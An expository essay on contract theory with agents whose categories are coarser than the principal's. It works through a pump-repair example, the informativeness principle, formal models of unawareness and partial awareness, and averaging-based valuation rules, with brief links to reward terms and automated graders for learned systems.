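# Designing contracts and reward terms for an agent whose categories are coarser than the principal's

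## The contracting problem and the terms it needs

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can pay another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot watch. Its standard models assume that both parties sort possible events into the same categories, but often they do not. Suppose a factory hires a contractor to repair a pump and agrees to pay if the pump works afterwards. The factory's engineers distinguish a sound repair from one that gets the pump running but hides a fault, such as a cracked seal that will fail in a few months. The contractor counts any running pump as working and reads the whole contract that way. The factory can add a clause that pays only for sound repairs, but this may not change how the contractor works, because a contractor who does not distinguish the two kinds of repair may understand little of the clause.

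Developers face a related problem when a learned system does not distinguish the cases that a reward term is about. A reward term is one component of the score they use to train or instruct the system. The economics comes first because the problem has exact definitions there.

### States, partitions and categories

A state is a full description of how things turn out, as fine as the payments could ever need. The pump has four, and since each is simply a way the job can end, "outcome" will do as a name for them:

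1. a sound repair;
2. the pump works, with a hidden fault;
3. the pump stops, although the work was careful;
4. the pump stops, with damage.

"Careful" in outcome 3 describes the workmanship an inspector would find on opening the pump, not the contractor's hidden choice of effort, so outcome 3 can follow from either choice.

A partition divides the states into categories so that each state belongs to exactly one. Whoever holds the partition treats each category as a single situation. The factory's partition has four categories, one for each outcome. The contractor's has two: "works", which contains outcomes 1 and 2, and "stops", which contains 3 and 4. Each of the contractor's categories is a union of the factory's, so the contractor's partition is coarser and the two are nested.

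Two partitions can also cross, meaning that neither is coarser than the other. For example, a factory's records might show only whether the pump runs, while the contractor sorts jobs by the quality of its own workmanship, with outcomes 1 and 3 in one category and 2 and 4 in the other. Crossing causes trouble even for a simple contract, because a flat fee for a running pump is constant within each of the factory's categories but varies within both of the contractor's.

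All this supposes one list of states in which both parties' categories can appear, an assumption that needs a check of its own.

### The contract and its constraints

A contract is a list of payments, one for each state. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), a survey for computer scientists, describes the order of events. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or refuses. An agent that accepts then takes an action. The action and chance together produce a state, and the principal pays the amount listed for that state. Payments depend on the state because the principal cannot see the action. The agent bears the cost of the action while the principal gets the result, and economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard.

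The contract has to pass two tests. The participation constraint requires that the agent, by its own estimate, prefers the contract to refusing it. The incentive constraint requires that the agent, again by its own estimate, prefers the wanted action to the others. Write *q* for the probability of a state under the wanted action, *p* for its probability under the alternative, *t* for the payment in that state and *c* for the cost of the wanted action. If the alternative costs nothing, refusing is worth zero, and the agent distinguishes every state, the constraints are:

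- participation: Σ *q t* − *c* ≥ 0
- incentive: Σ *q t* − *c* ≥ Σ *p t*

with each sum running over all the states. Textbooks can usually drop the words "by its own estimate", because the agent in a textbook computes these sums correctly. An agent that merges states computes something else, and its choices follow its own figures.

Most of the models below assume limited liability, which means that payments to the agent cannot fall below zero. Without this limit, the principal could sell the agent the whole project for its full expected gain. A risk-neutral agent (one that values a gamble at its average payout) would then choose the best action on its own, since it would keep everything the work produces. Dütting and colleagues regard such a sale as unrealistic because the principal is usually the party with the money to bear the risk.

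### Facts that nobody can see or prove, and distinctions that the agent does not use

Coarse categories are easy to confuse with two better-known problems.

The agent may be unable to observe a fact. The seal sits inside the housing, so the contractor may be unable to tell on the day of the repair whether it has cracked. Standard theory handles this well, since nobody knows the final state at signing in any case. A contractor who knows that seals sometimes crack can estimate the probability that this one is sound, and value a bonus for a sound seal at that probability times the bonus.

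A court may be unable to verify a fact that both parties understand, and then no enforceable payment can depend on it. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, models this limit by treating true performance as the state and letting the contract refer only to a performance measure, which is a noisy signal of that state. A contract can also leave out a distinction that later matters. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door but cannot specify in advance what purity means, because coal has so many possible impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. By then both sides can tell the two kinds of coal apart, but the contract gives the plant no claim to the better kind.

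Automated graders have the same limit as courts. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) considers a submission that lacks an item required under one set of terms but optional under another. A grader that sees only the submission must return the same verdict under both. Letting it decide partly at random does not help, since the odds of each verdict are then the same under both. Solving the problem requires giving the grader better access. In the automated service contracts of *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a program outside the AI agent's session reads the state of the service directly and ignores the agent's own report. In one case there, much like the pump case, an agent acted on the wrong object. The service accepted the call and its health indicator stayed green, but the thing that should have changed had not.

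Now suppose that the factory can open the pump, that any court would accept its inspector's report, and that the contractor is free to look as well. The contractor may still value the contract as though only two things could happen, because it does not use the distinction when it works out what the contract is worth. The rest of the analysis is about this problem. Better instruments would not solve it, so the factory has to explain the distinction or find payments that work without it.

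Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, formally models such an agent. In her example, a firm's owner hires a manager who has never considered that one of the firm's products may harm its customers. Such harm would mean a recall and heavy legal liabilities, and the manager's effort affects whether the danger becomes public. The project's outcome is observable and verifiable in the model, so the only gap is in the manager's awareness of what could happen. Auster describes a state as a string of yes-or-no answers, one for each contingency. Two contingencies give four states, but an agent who knows of only one contingency perceives two states.

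Auster's manager is unaware, meaning he lacks the distinction and does not suspect that it exists. A contractor might instead know about hidden faults but leave them out of the calculation, perhaps because no client has ever based payment on them. Both count here as agents with coarse categories, though they may well react differently to a clause about hidden faults. Auster also assumes that her agent proceeds as if the events it has not thought of do not happen. This is one of several ways an agent could value a payment that varies within one of its categories.

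### The informativeness principle

It helps to know which distinctions the principal would base pay on if the agent used them all before asking what to do about the ones the agent lacks. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) argues that pay should depend on a signal only if the signal carries information about the agent's action beyond what the contract already uses. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and most later work starts from it.

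The exact condition is short. Let *x* be the result that the contract already pays on, *y* an additional signal and *a* the action. The signal is uninformative when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*),

so that the action appears only in a factor without *y*. Anyone who knows *x* then learns nothing more about the action from *y*. Holmstrom proved the principle in both directions: a contract that uses *y* can make both parties better off if *y* is informative, however noisy it is, and cannot do so if *y* is uninformative.

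His own example resembles the pump example. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run, but one of its components is outside his control. If someone can tell which component failed, his pay should depend on it, and he should receive more when the failure was outside his control. A given level of effort is then cheaper to obtain than when nobody can tell. Similarly, farm workers should not be held responsible for a harvest that a natural disaster destroyed.

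The informativeness principle is considered the most robust result on moral hazard, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, and researchers have judged the pay of chief executives by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. Holmstrom assumed a risk-averse agent and payments that could rise or fall. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, studied a risk-neutral agent with two effort levels and no negative pay. They found that even an informative signal can be worthless in this setting, though uninformative signals are still always worthless. If the agent already gets nothing after a bad result, a bad signal cannot lower the pay any further.

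Their result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a category under the action the principal wants divided by its probability under the alternative. In one of their examples, the ratio is 8/3 when output is high, whatever the signal, and 1/3 or 2/3 when output is low, depending on the signal. The signal carries information about effort, but the best contract doesn't use it. A signal belongs in the contract only if it changes the ratio where the ratio is highest, because the agent is paid only there.

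### The running example and its benchmark

The pump example uses invented numbers, which stay the same from here on. The contractor either makes an effort, which costs it 6, or makes none, which costs it nothing. Both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative, and refusing the contract is worth zero to the contractor. We assume the effort is worth what the factory must pay for it, so the only task is to find the cheapest payments that induce the contractor to make it.

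| Outcome | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound repair | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 2. Works, hidden fault | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3. Stops, careful work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4. Stops, damage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the contractor distinguishes all four outcomes, a payment *t* on one of them costs the factory *q t* on average when the contractor makes the effort, and raises the contractor's gain from effort by (*q* − *p*) *t*. Each unit of expected cost therefore adds 1 − *p*/*q* units of incentive. This is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 for outcome 1 and zero for outcome 3. It is negative for outcomes 2 and 4, which are more likely without effort, so paying on them rewards carelessness.

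The factory should pay only for outcome 1. The incentive constraint is (0.5 − 0.2) *t* ≥ 6, so the smallest payment that works is 20. The factory pays it half the time, at an expected cost of 10. No other contract costs less, because each unit of expected payment creates at most 0.6 units of incentive, and the factory needs 6. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that, with two actions, the cheapest contract always pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio.

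At a payment of exactly 20, the contractor expects to net 4 with effort (10 less the 6 it spends) and also 4 without (a 0.2 chance of 20). The usual convention settles such ties in the principal's favour, and a payment slightly above 20 would remove the tie. The contractor will accept the job, since refusing yields zero. It keeps the surplus of 4 because of limited liability. If the factory could charge the contractor 4 for taking the job, the factory's expected cost would fall to 6, the cost of the effort.

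The ratios do not match a factory's ranking of the outcomes. A pump that runs with a hidden fault is probably more useful this month than one that has stopped, yet a stoppage after careful work (ratio 1) is weaker evidence against the contractor than a hidden fault (ratio 0.5). *The Complexity of Contracts*, by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, traces this kind of mismatch to the two roles of an outcome, which brings the principal some value and also signals the action. The signal is imperfect. A hidden fault does not prove that the contractor was lazy, because one careful job in five ends that way. The automated checks in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* have the same limit, since they establish whether the agent met its obligation but not why it failed to.

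The figure of 20 also depends on exact probabilities. If a contractor that makes no effort gets a sound repair slightly more often than one time in five, 20 is too little to induce effort. Dütting and colleagues count this sensitivity among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts.

The contractor of the opening case does not make two of the distinctions among the four outcomes. The first, between outcomes 3 and 4, is informative about effort, with ratios of 1 and 0.5, but the contract pays nothing on either outcome, so a factory that lost this distinction would still pay 10. The second is between outcomes 1 and 2, where the contract pays 20 on one and nothing on the other. A contractor that sees only "works" may not value that difference as assumed in the benchmark, so the cost of hiring it needs a separate calculation.

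## Whether principal and agent can be assumed to share a state space

The factory's engineers drew up the four outcomes of the pump job, and the contractor's two categories then appeared as groups of those outcomes. This is convenient, but the contractor had no part in writing the list and may never have seen it. A single list of states can stand for three different assumptions:

1. The analyst, meaning whoever works out the contract, has one list fine enough to express both parties' categories.
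2. Both parties use that list when they make decisions.
3. Both parties know that both use it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Economists call this common knowledge.

An analyst who knows every distinction that either party makes can usually list the states easily by combining those distinctions. For example, "does the pump run?" and "was the workmanship good?" together give four states. Textbook contracts also need both parties to use this list, because the agent in them adds up payments over the states itself. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, point out that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty, built the use of such a list into his framework rather than stating it as an axiom. The parties need common knowledge of the list when one of them has to protect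 itself, either by writing a clause or by drawing conclusions from what the other leaves unsaid.

A factory designing payments for a contractor with coarser categories needs no list of outcomes beyond the analyst's four, provided it knows the contractor's categories and how the contractor values a payment that varies within one of them. But it cannot treat the contractor as an ordinary user of that list who lacks information.

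### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

In standard models of knowledge, a partition represents what a person can find out. If the contractor is modelled with the factory's four outcomes, grouped into its own two categories, it cannot tell a sound repair from a hidden fault, so it never knows that a repair is sound. But it knows that it does not know this, because "the contractor does not know that the repair is sound" is true in all four outcomes, and therefore in every outcome the contractor considers possible. Economists call this property negative introspection. It fits a contractor who cannot see inside the housing, but not one who never thinks of cracked seals.

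Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a homeowner who signs a building contract without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know about the rule, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about it. Hart, whose power plant example appeared earlier, had failed to foresee the same problem when he planned his own house.

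One option is to keep the list of states and drop negative introspection, as several economists had tried. Dekel and colleagues test this on Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl at a canine one. When both animals stay silent, Watson doesn't conclude that nobody came, so he seems unaware of what the silence means. Oddly, the formal definitions then imply that Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of him.

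Their theorem shows that the trouble is general. Let Ω be the list of states and an event *E* any set of them. Write *K*(*E*) for the states in which the agent knows that *E* has occurred, *U*(*E*) for those in which it is unaware of *E*, and ¬*E* for the states outside *E*. They ask three things of unawareness:

- Plausibility: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). An agent unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*.
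- KU introspection: *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of this particular event, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
- AU introspection: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). An agent unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.

A fourth condition, necessitation, concerns knowledge: *K*(Ω) = Ω, so the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as that the pump either works or does not. Together the four conditions imply that *U*(*E*) is empty for every event, so the agent is unaware of nothing. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, writes the proof in one line:

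*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅.

In words:

1. An agent unaware of *E* is unaware of being unaware of *E*, by AU introspection.
2. Plausibility, applied to the event *U*(*E*), then implies that the agent does not know that it does not know *U*(*E*).
3. By KU introspection the agent never knows *U*(*E*), so "the agent does not know *U*(*E*)" is true in every state. As a set of states, it is Ω.
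4. The agent therefore fails to know Ω, which necessitation forbids.

Dropping necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if an agent who knows *E* still knows whatever *E* implies, then an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dropping this condition too allows examples of partial unawareness, but they violate a very mild requirement, that an agent aware of a statement should know that the statement implies itself. If this requirement is imposed, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

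They trace the problem to the fact that a state in a standard model is both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent has not thought of some possibility, its descriptions ought to be less complete than the analyst's.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem imposes the three axioms on every state, including states included only to describe what the agent considers possible. They build a three-state model in which the axioms hold at the state representing the real situation, and the agent is still unaware of something there. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead rejects necessitation, because an agent with gaps in its awareness violates it, and proposes a weaker version that allows unawareness.

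But Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result whose conditions need to hold only at the real state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not *A*" is also aware of *A*, and that an agent aware of "*A* and *B*" is also aware of both *A* and *B*. In a state space, every event equals its intersection with Ω, the set of all states, so an agent aware of even one event is aware of Ω. The agent is then also aware of the empty set, because Ω is its complement. The empty set equals its intersection with any other event, so the agent is aware of every event.

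Whether awareness obeys the rule about "*A* and *B*" depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it, and they argue that the rule fails for two of these three senses. Contracts mostly involve attention. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) say in their survey, *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, that contracting parties could typically include the contingencies they miss if they took enough time. A standard state space may therefore be good enough for some inattentive contractors, but only if the analyst keeps track of which states describe the world and which describe the contractor's view of it.

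### A lattice of state spaces

The best-known way to keep track gives each level of awareness its own list. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, arrange these lists in a lattice, an ordering from poorer to richer in which any two lists have a richest list below both and a poorest list above both. Take two statements about the pump, "it works" and "the workmanship is good". They generate four spaces:

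| Statements the space can express | States in the space |
|---|---|
| Both | Outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| "It works" only | Works; stops |
| "The workmanship is good" only | Good; bad |
| Neither | One blank state |

Projections link the spaces by mapping each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one, leaving out any detail the poorer space cannot express. Outcomes 1 and 2 both project to "works", and outcomes 3 and 4 to "stops", which are the contractor's two categories. The factory can therefore still describe the contractor's categories as a coarser partition of its own list, as long as it remembers that the contractor sees only the two projected states.

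An event consists of a set of states in one space and all the states in richer spaces that project into that set. The event "the workmanship is good" contains the state "good" and outcomes 1 and 3. Its negation contains "bad" and outcomes 2 and 4. The states "works" and "stops" belong to neither, because the statement is neither true nor false in those states.

Suppose that the contractor has only the statement "it works", so at signing it considers two states possible, "works" and "stops". It does not know that the pump will work, because "stops" is one of the states, and it knows that it does not know. It can therefore reason about whether the pump will run, but is uncertain of the answer. In contrast, it is unaware of the quality of the work. It does not know that the workmanship will be good, and it does not know that it does not know, because any statement about its knowledge of workmanship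 mentions workmanship, and such a statement is neither true nor false in the two states it considers.

The impossibility proof fails at its last two steps. "The agent does not know *U*(*E*)" is now true only in the states that can express *E*, rather than in every state, as before. An agent who does not know that statement is just unaware of *E*, which is what the proof assumed at the start, so there is no contradiction.

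Heifetz and colleagues also show how a shared state space can fail because each party is unaware of something the other is aware of. The owner of a firm worth 100 is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower its value by 10, but unaware of a possible innovation that would raise it by 10. A buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit, and offers 100. She thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110, and the owner thinks it is worth 90 or 100, so both strictly prefer to trade. Each thinks the other values the firm at exactly 100 and is indifferent. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, and each expects to gain, even though the trade only transfers value between them. Heifetz and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a standard state space where whatever anyone knows is true.

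In this structure, two parties who are both aware of an event are also aware that both are aware of it. They may still not know that both are aware of it, since each can be unsure what the other has thought of. So two parties can use the same list without having common knowledge that they do.

The lattice leaves open how the contractor pictures a running pump. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, distinguish an agent whose states each cover several of the analyst's from an agent who leaves out some states by implicitly assuming that a statement is false. For a contractor of the first kind, "works" covers both a sound repair and a hidden fault. A contractor of the second kind pictures only a sound repair, so a cracked seal would surprise them. In Auster's contract model, which uses the lattice, the manager is of the second kind.

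### Recovering an agent's categories from its choices

A factory that stops assuming its contractor shares its list of states has to find out what list the contractor uses. Minardi and Savochkin work out when an observer can infer that list from choices alone.

Their example is an investor in a firm that will pay one dividend at the end of the year and close. The dividend is $4 if demand is strong and the firm expands, $2 if demand is strong and the firm does not expand, and $1 if demand is weak. The analyst knows that a low mid-year profit can mean weak demand or heavy spending on expansion. At the start of the year, the investor will pay something for an option to buy a share at $3, so she must think a $4 dividend is possible. After a report of low mid-year profit, she will pay at most $1 for a share. If she gave expansion any probability, she would now pay more than $1, and if she gave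 it none, she would have paid nothing for the option. No probabilities on the analyst's three states fit both choices, so she must be dividing the possibilities differently. Perhaps she thinks a low mid-year profit means a low dividend.

To find those lines, the analyst observes how the agent ranks bets before and after it learns that some event has occurred. A state counts as still possible for the agent if changing a payoff in that state alone can change its ranking. Two states belong to the same category if, whatever the agent learns, either both remain possible or neither does. Minardi and Savochkin prove that nine conditions on the rankings hold exactly when the agent behaves as if it had at least three such categories. Such an agent gives each bet a value in each category and adds up these values. After news, it drops the categories that it judges inconsistent with what it has learned.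 Two of the conditions are that the agent carries out the plans it made beforehand and that news of a broader event leaves at least as many states possible.

Such an agent makes two kinds of mistake from the analyst's point of view. It may treat a state as possible after the news has ruled it out, or treat a state as impossible although the news left it open, as the investor did with expansion. In the pump case, the factory could tell the contractor that the repair was not sound and then offer a claim that pays only for a sound repair. A contractor who still gave something for the claim would be merging outcomes 1 and 2. (With two categories, the contractor falls one short of the theorem's minimum, so this illustrates only the logic.)

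The full method requires a complete ranking of bets before any news and another after every possible event. With four outcomes there are 14 such events, excluding the empty one and the whole list, and with ten there are 1,022. The news must also leave the agent's understanding unchanged. This is hard to ensure here, because telling the contractor that a running pump was not soundly repaired may supply the distinction it lacked. Minardi and Savochkin also assume that the agent draws no distinction the analyst has missed. Finally, the analyst cannot tell from the rankings why an agent uses its categories. It may be unaware of some differences, prefer to ignore them, or be saving effort.

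Few factories could collect the many rankings needed to recover the agent's own list of states. Rejecting the assumption that the principal and agent share a list takes far less evidence, and two choices were enough in the investor's case.

### A buyer who cannot write the clause she needs

The less aware party has been passive so far. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) ask how such a party can protect itself. Their example is a buyer who wants a quantum computer. She knows from a magazine that quantum computers factor integers faster than ordinary ones, but she has never heard of the qubit states they depend on.

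Halpern and Piermont describe a partially aware buyer with a logic of objects, properties and concepts, where a concept is a combination of properties. For example, a quantum computer is a computer with a certain quantum property. The buyer has the concept of a quantum computer but no term for the property that defines it. She can still reason that some property separates quantum computers from ordinary ones, and she may value such a machine. But there might be two candidate properties, one she would want and one she would not, and she has no words to tell them apart.

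Whether this hurts her depends on what she knows about the seller:

| | Buyer knows that the seller understands the difference | Buyer does not know this |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer understands both possibilities but not which is true | A seller with the right machine proves it, and silence means the wrong one | A clause makes the sale conditional on the right machine |
| Buyer lacks the property that separates them | Buyer purchases only if the seller explains the difference and the machine has the right property | Seller can stay silent, and the buyer cannot write the clause |

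When the buyer knows that the seller understands the difference, she can treat silence as a bad sign, so a seller with the right machine has good reason to speak up if he can support his claim. When she does not know this, silence may come from a seller who knows no more than she does. A buyer who is merely uncertain can then protect herself with a conditional clause, but an unaware buyer cannot, because the clause would have to name a difference that she cannot express. Halpern and Piermont conclude that contracts depend critically on the parties' common knowledge of the state space. They add that this may help explain costly contract disputes, and that a legal system can help trade by punishing sellers who strategically conceal what they know.

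Partial awareness also lets the buyer protect herself through the contract. Suppose a company sells computers under a brand name, and the buyer learns that the brand covers exactly the computers with the property she does not want. She can then demand the right to return her computer if it falls under the brand, even though she still doesn't understand either property. The brand name serves as a proxy for the distinction between them.

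A concept can work as a proxy even when the buyer is unsure of its definition. In a second example, the buyer wants a computer only if it has property *Q*, of which neither party is aware. Both are aware of another property, *P*, and of the concept "quantum computer". Three states are possible:

| State | Computer has *P* | Computer has *Q* | Counts as a quantum computer | Buyer wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
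| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | No | No | Yes | No |

In states A and B, "quantum computer" means a machine with both properties. In state C it means something else, and a machine with neither property qualifies. A clause that requires a quantum computer fails in state C, and a clause that requires *P* fails in state B. A clause that requires both is true only in state A, so it gives the buyer what a clause about *Q* would have given her.

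Suppose both parties are aware of the same properties and concepts, consider finitely many states possible, and value objects only by properties and concepts they are aware of. Halpern and Piermont prove that there is then a contract that both can state, that both will accept, and that leaves no gain from trade unused. If each party also knows what the other is aware of, both can be sure in advance that such a contract exists. If they value objects by properties alone, they gain nothing from mentioning concepts in the contract.

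Halpern and Piermont's assumption that both parties are equally aware matters. In their last example, each of two owners is aware of a property that the other is unaware of, and an exchange suits both in only one of three states. Neither owner can distinguish that state from one in which the exchange would harm the other owner, so neither can propose the right contract. Halpern and Piermont defend the assumption by arguing that both parties will have read the contract. That is reasonable for a signed contract but, as they note, may be false while the parties are still writing it.

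Their examples involve exchanging objects, and nobody has to be motivated to work. In the pump case, a proxy must also motivate effort. Suppose the manufacturer sells a test that a repair passes exactly when it is sound, and the contractor knows the test by name but not what it measures. If the contractor knows from its records that half of its careful jobs pass and a fifth of its careless ones do, it can decide how to respond to a bonus of 20 for a pass, and the benchmark contract works without mentioning seals. If it has no idea how effort changes the pass rate, the test still keeps the factory from paying for bad repairs, but it gives the contractor no clear reason to take more care.

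### Whether unawareness is only a belief of probability zero

Economists have often suggested that this machinery is unnecessary. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who had encountered the "folk wisdom" that unawareness is "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief". On this view, a contractor who never thinks of cracked seals assigns them zero probability, which the standard model handles easily.

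Schipper proposes a test to distinguish giving an event probability zero from not considering it at all. A buyer is choosing among three contracts for a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit. Under contract 2, the seller bears it. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but dislikes contract 3, because she is certain she will pay the extra sum. A buyer indifferent among all three would have to give probability zero both to the lawsuit and to its absence. The two probabilities must sum to one, so she must instead have left the question of a lawsuit out of her valuation.

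The test works only if the buyer can read the three contracts without starting to think about lawsuits. Schipper concedes that choices reveal very little about unawareness when reading the terms changes what the reader has in mind. He also shows that an analyst can reproduce the unaware buyer's choices with a single probability measure over all the spaces combined, one that assigns zero to everything she does not consider. He regards this measure as the analyst's construction, not the buyer's belief, but the objectors can fairly reply that it predicts the same behaviour.

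Being unaware of a contingency differs from giving it probability zero. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues observe that a trivially true remark such as "the seal might or might not crack" can change the decision of a person who had not thought of seals, but tells nothing new to a person who has considered the matter and settled on zero. They also note that firms sign short contracts partly because people find it easier to anticipate what matters next year than what matters in ten years. Parties who gave distant contingencies probability zero would see no drawback in leaving them out, so they would never choose a short contract for this reason.

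Zero probabilities may therefore be adequate for predicting how a contractor responds to a fixed contract, if they match how the contractor reads the terms, but they are inadequate for deciding whether to mention the seal.

### Whether foreseeing payoffs is enough

Maskin and Tirole (1999) raised a different objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that parties need not describe future states in advance if they can foresee the payoffs those states might bring and how likely each payoff is. The contract can set up a procedure in which the parties report afterward what happened, with payments that make honest reports worthwhile. The homeowner's contract would not have to mention driveways if it included a procedure for dealing with expensive obstacles and the parties had a fair idea of how expensive obstacles can be.

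A related idea, which goes back to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, is to take the available actions as given and define a state as a list of what each action would yield. With three actions, every triple of payoffs is a state, so no possibility can be missing. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues call this a natural description for a fully rational person who knows that her picture of the world is incomplete. But they object that Savage's method of deriving beliefs from choices would then require her to rank a vast number of artificial bets, which nobody could ever observe.

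The premise is the weak point for contracts with coarse agents, because an unaware agent has the wrong payoffs in mind as well as the wrong states. The buyer in the speculative trade expects the firm to be worth 100 or 110 and never considers 90. A contractor who treats all running pumps alike does not foresee that he might not be paid for one of them. A reporting procedure cannot correct this in time, because the contractor decides whether to sign, and how carefully to work, before anyone opens the pump.

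The argument is persuasive where its premise holds. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter who has never thought about most of what can delay a journey but has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Nothing he has failed to foresee would change his choice of route. A contractor with a long record of test results is in the same position.

### Signs that the parties do or do not share a list

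A factory cannot look up the contractor's state space, but it can look for evidence. Each of these observations also has a less interesting explanation:

| What the factory observes | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing a draft, the contractor lists the same outcomes as the factory | Both use the same list | The contractor copied a standard form and ignores half of it when setting a price |
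| The contractor changes its price on hearing that a seal might or might not crack | It had not thought of seals | It took the remark as a hint about this particular pump |
| The contractor is indifferent to a bonus for a sound repair and also to a bonus for a hidden fault | It leaves the distinction out of its valuation | The bonuses are too small to bother with |
| The contractor's prices before and after partial news fit no set of probabilities | It sorts the outcomes differently | It made a mistake in the arithmetic |
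| The contractor uses a term correctly but cannot say what defines it | It is partially aware, and a named test could serve as a proxy | It knows the definition from practice and cannot put it into words |

The assumption that principal and agent share a state space is safer for short, routine jobs that both have done many times, especially if they have already settled disputes under the same terms. It is less safe for long contracts and new technology. It is also doubtful when both sides are very pleased with a clause that only moves money between them, unless they differ in their attitude to risk or openly disagree about the odds.

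Several of the checks can show the contractor the distinction that the factory is testing for, so the factory should ask for the contractor's own list first and mention seals last.

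## How an agent values a payment that varies within one of its categories

Suppose the factory knows that its contractor sorts jobs into "works" and "stops". It still cannot predict how the contractor will value the benchmark contract, which pays 20 for a sound repair and nothing for a running pump with a hidden fault. The contractor counts both outcomes as "works" but uses only one payment figure for that category when it estimates the contract's value. The contractor's reading rule determines that figure from the two payments.

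Write *v*(*A*) for the value an agent puts on category *A*, and *Q*(*A*) and *P*(*A*) for the probability of that category under the wanted action and under the alternative. The agent's perceived gain from the wanted action, before its cost, is

Σ [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)] *v*(*A*),

with the sum running over the agent's own categories. Suppose the contractor knows that pumps run after 70% of careful jobs and 60% of careless ones. The contract pays nothing when the pump stops, so "stops" is worth zero, and the perceived gain from effort is 0.1 times the value of "works". Two contractors with the same categories and the same knowledge can still put quite different figures on "works".

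### Averaging by experienced frequency

An agent can value a category at the average of what it has paid in the past. If *f*(*s*) is the frequency with which state *s* has come up and *t*(*s*) is the payment in that state, then

*v*(*A*) = Σ *f*(*s*) *t*(*s*) / Σ *f*(*s*),

where both sums run over the states in *A*. This rule comes from game theory. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, surveys the work on it since he introduced it in 2005. His players bundle the situations in which others move into classes, learn only the average behaviour in each class, and then act as if others behaved that way in every situation in the class. In the pump case the other player is the factory, and its move is the payment it makes after a running pump.

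Jehiel's main argument for the rule is simplicity. If a player knows only the average behaviour in a class, the simplest theory that fits is that behaviour is the same throughout the class. Any other theory takes more effort to state and to check against the average. The classes may be coarse because the player receives feedback already pooled, because some features of a situation stand out more than others, or because the player simplifies to learn faster.

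*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) studies players who fit a possibly wrong model to their experience. If other people's behaviour within each class is independent of the state in that model, the resulting equilibria are exactly the same as Jehiel's.

After careful work, five out of seven running pumps are sound, so a contractor with a record of careful jobs values "works" at 20 × 5/7, or about 14.3. After careless work, only one running pump in three is sound, so a contractor with a record of careless jobs values it at about 6.7. The weights therefore depend on the contractor's own conduct. Jehiel shows the effect of this dependence in a small game. One player chooses left or right, and a second player answers each choice differently, but the first player tracks only the second's average answer. Whichever direction the first player always chooses, the answers it sees make the other look better,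 so it ends up mixing the two.

Even when the contractor's average payment is 14.3, effort seems to gain it only 1.43 and costs 6, so it stops making the effort and the average drifts down to 6.7. It then expects 0.6 × 6.7 = 4 per job, which is exactly what it receives. But it thinks careful work would bring in only 4.7 per job, when the true figure is 10. Experience will not correct this mistake as long as the contractor records only the average.

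Jehiel also describes a 2011 laboratory test with Huck and others. Subjects played two games equally often and received feedback on the other side's past play, either pooled over both games or separated by game. They behaved much as the theory predicts. Other subjects received raw records instead, and when these were hard to process, they sometimes averaged over both games unprompted. Jehiel describes the experimental work as still at an early stage.

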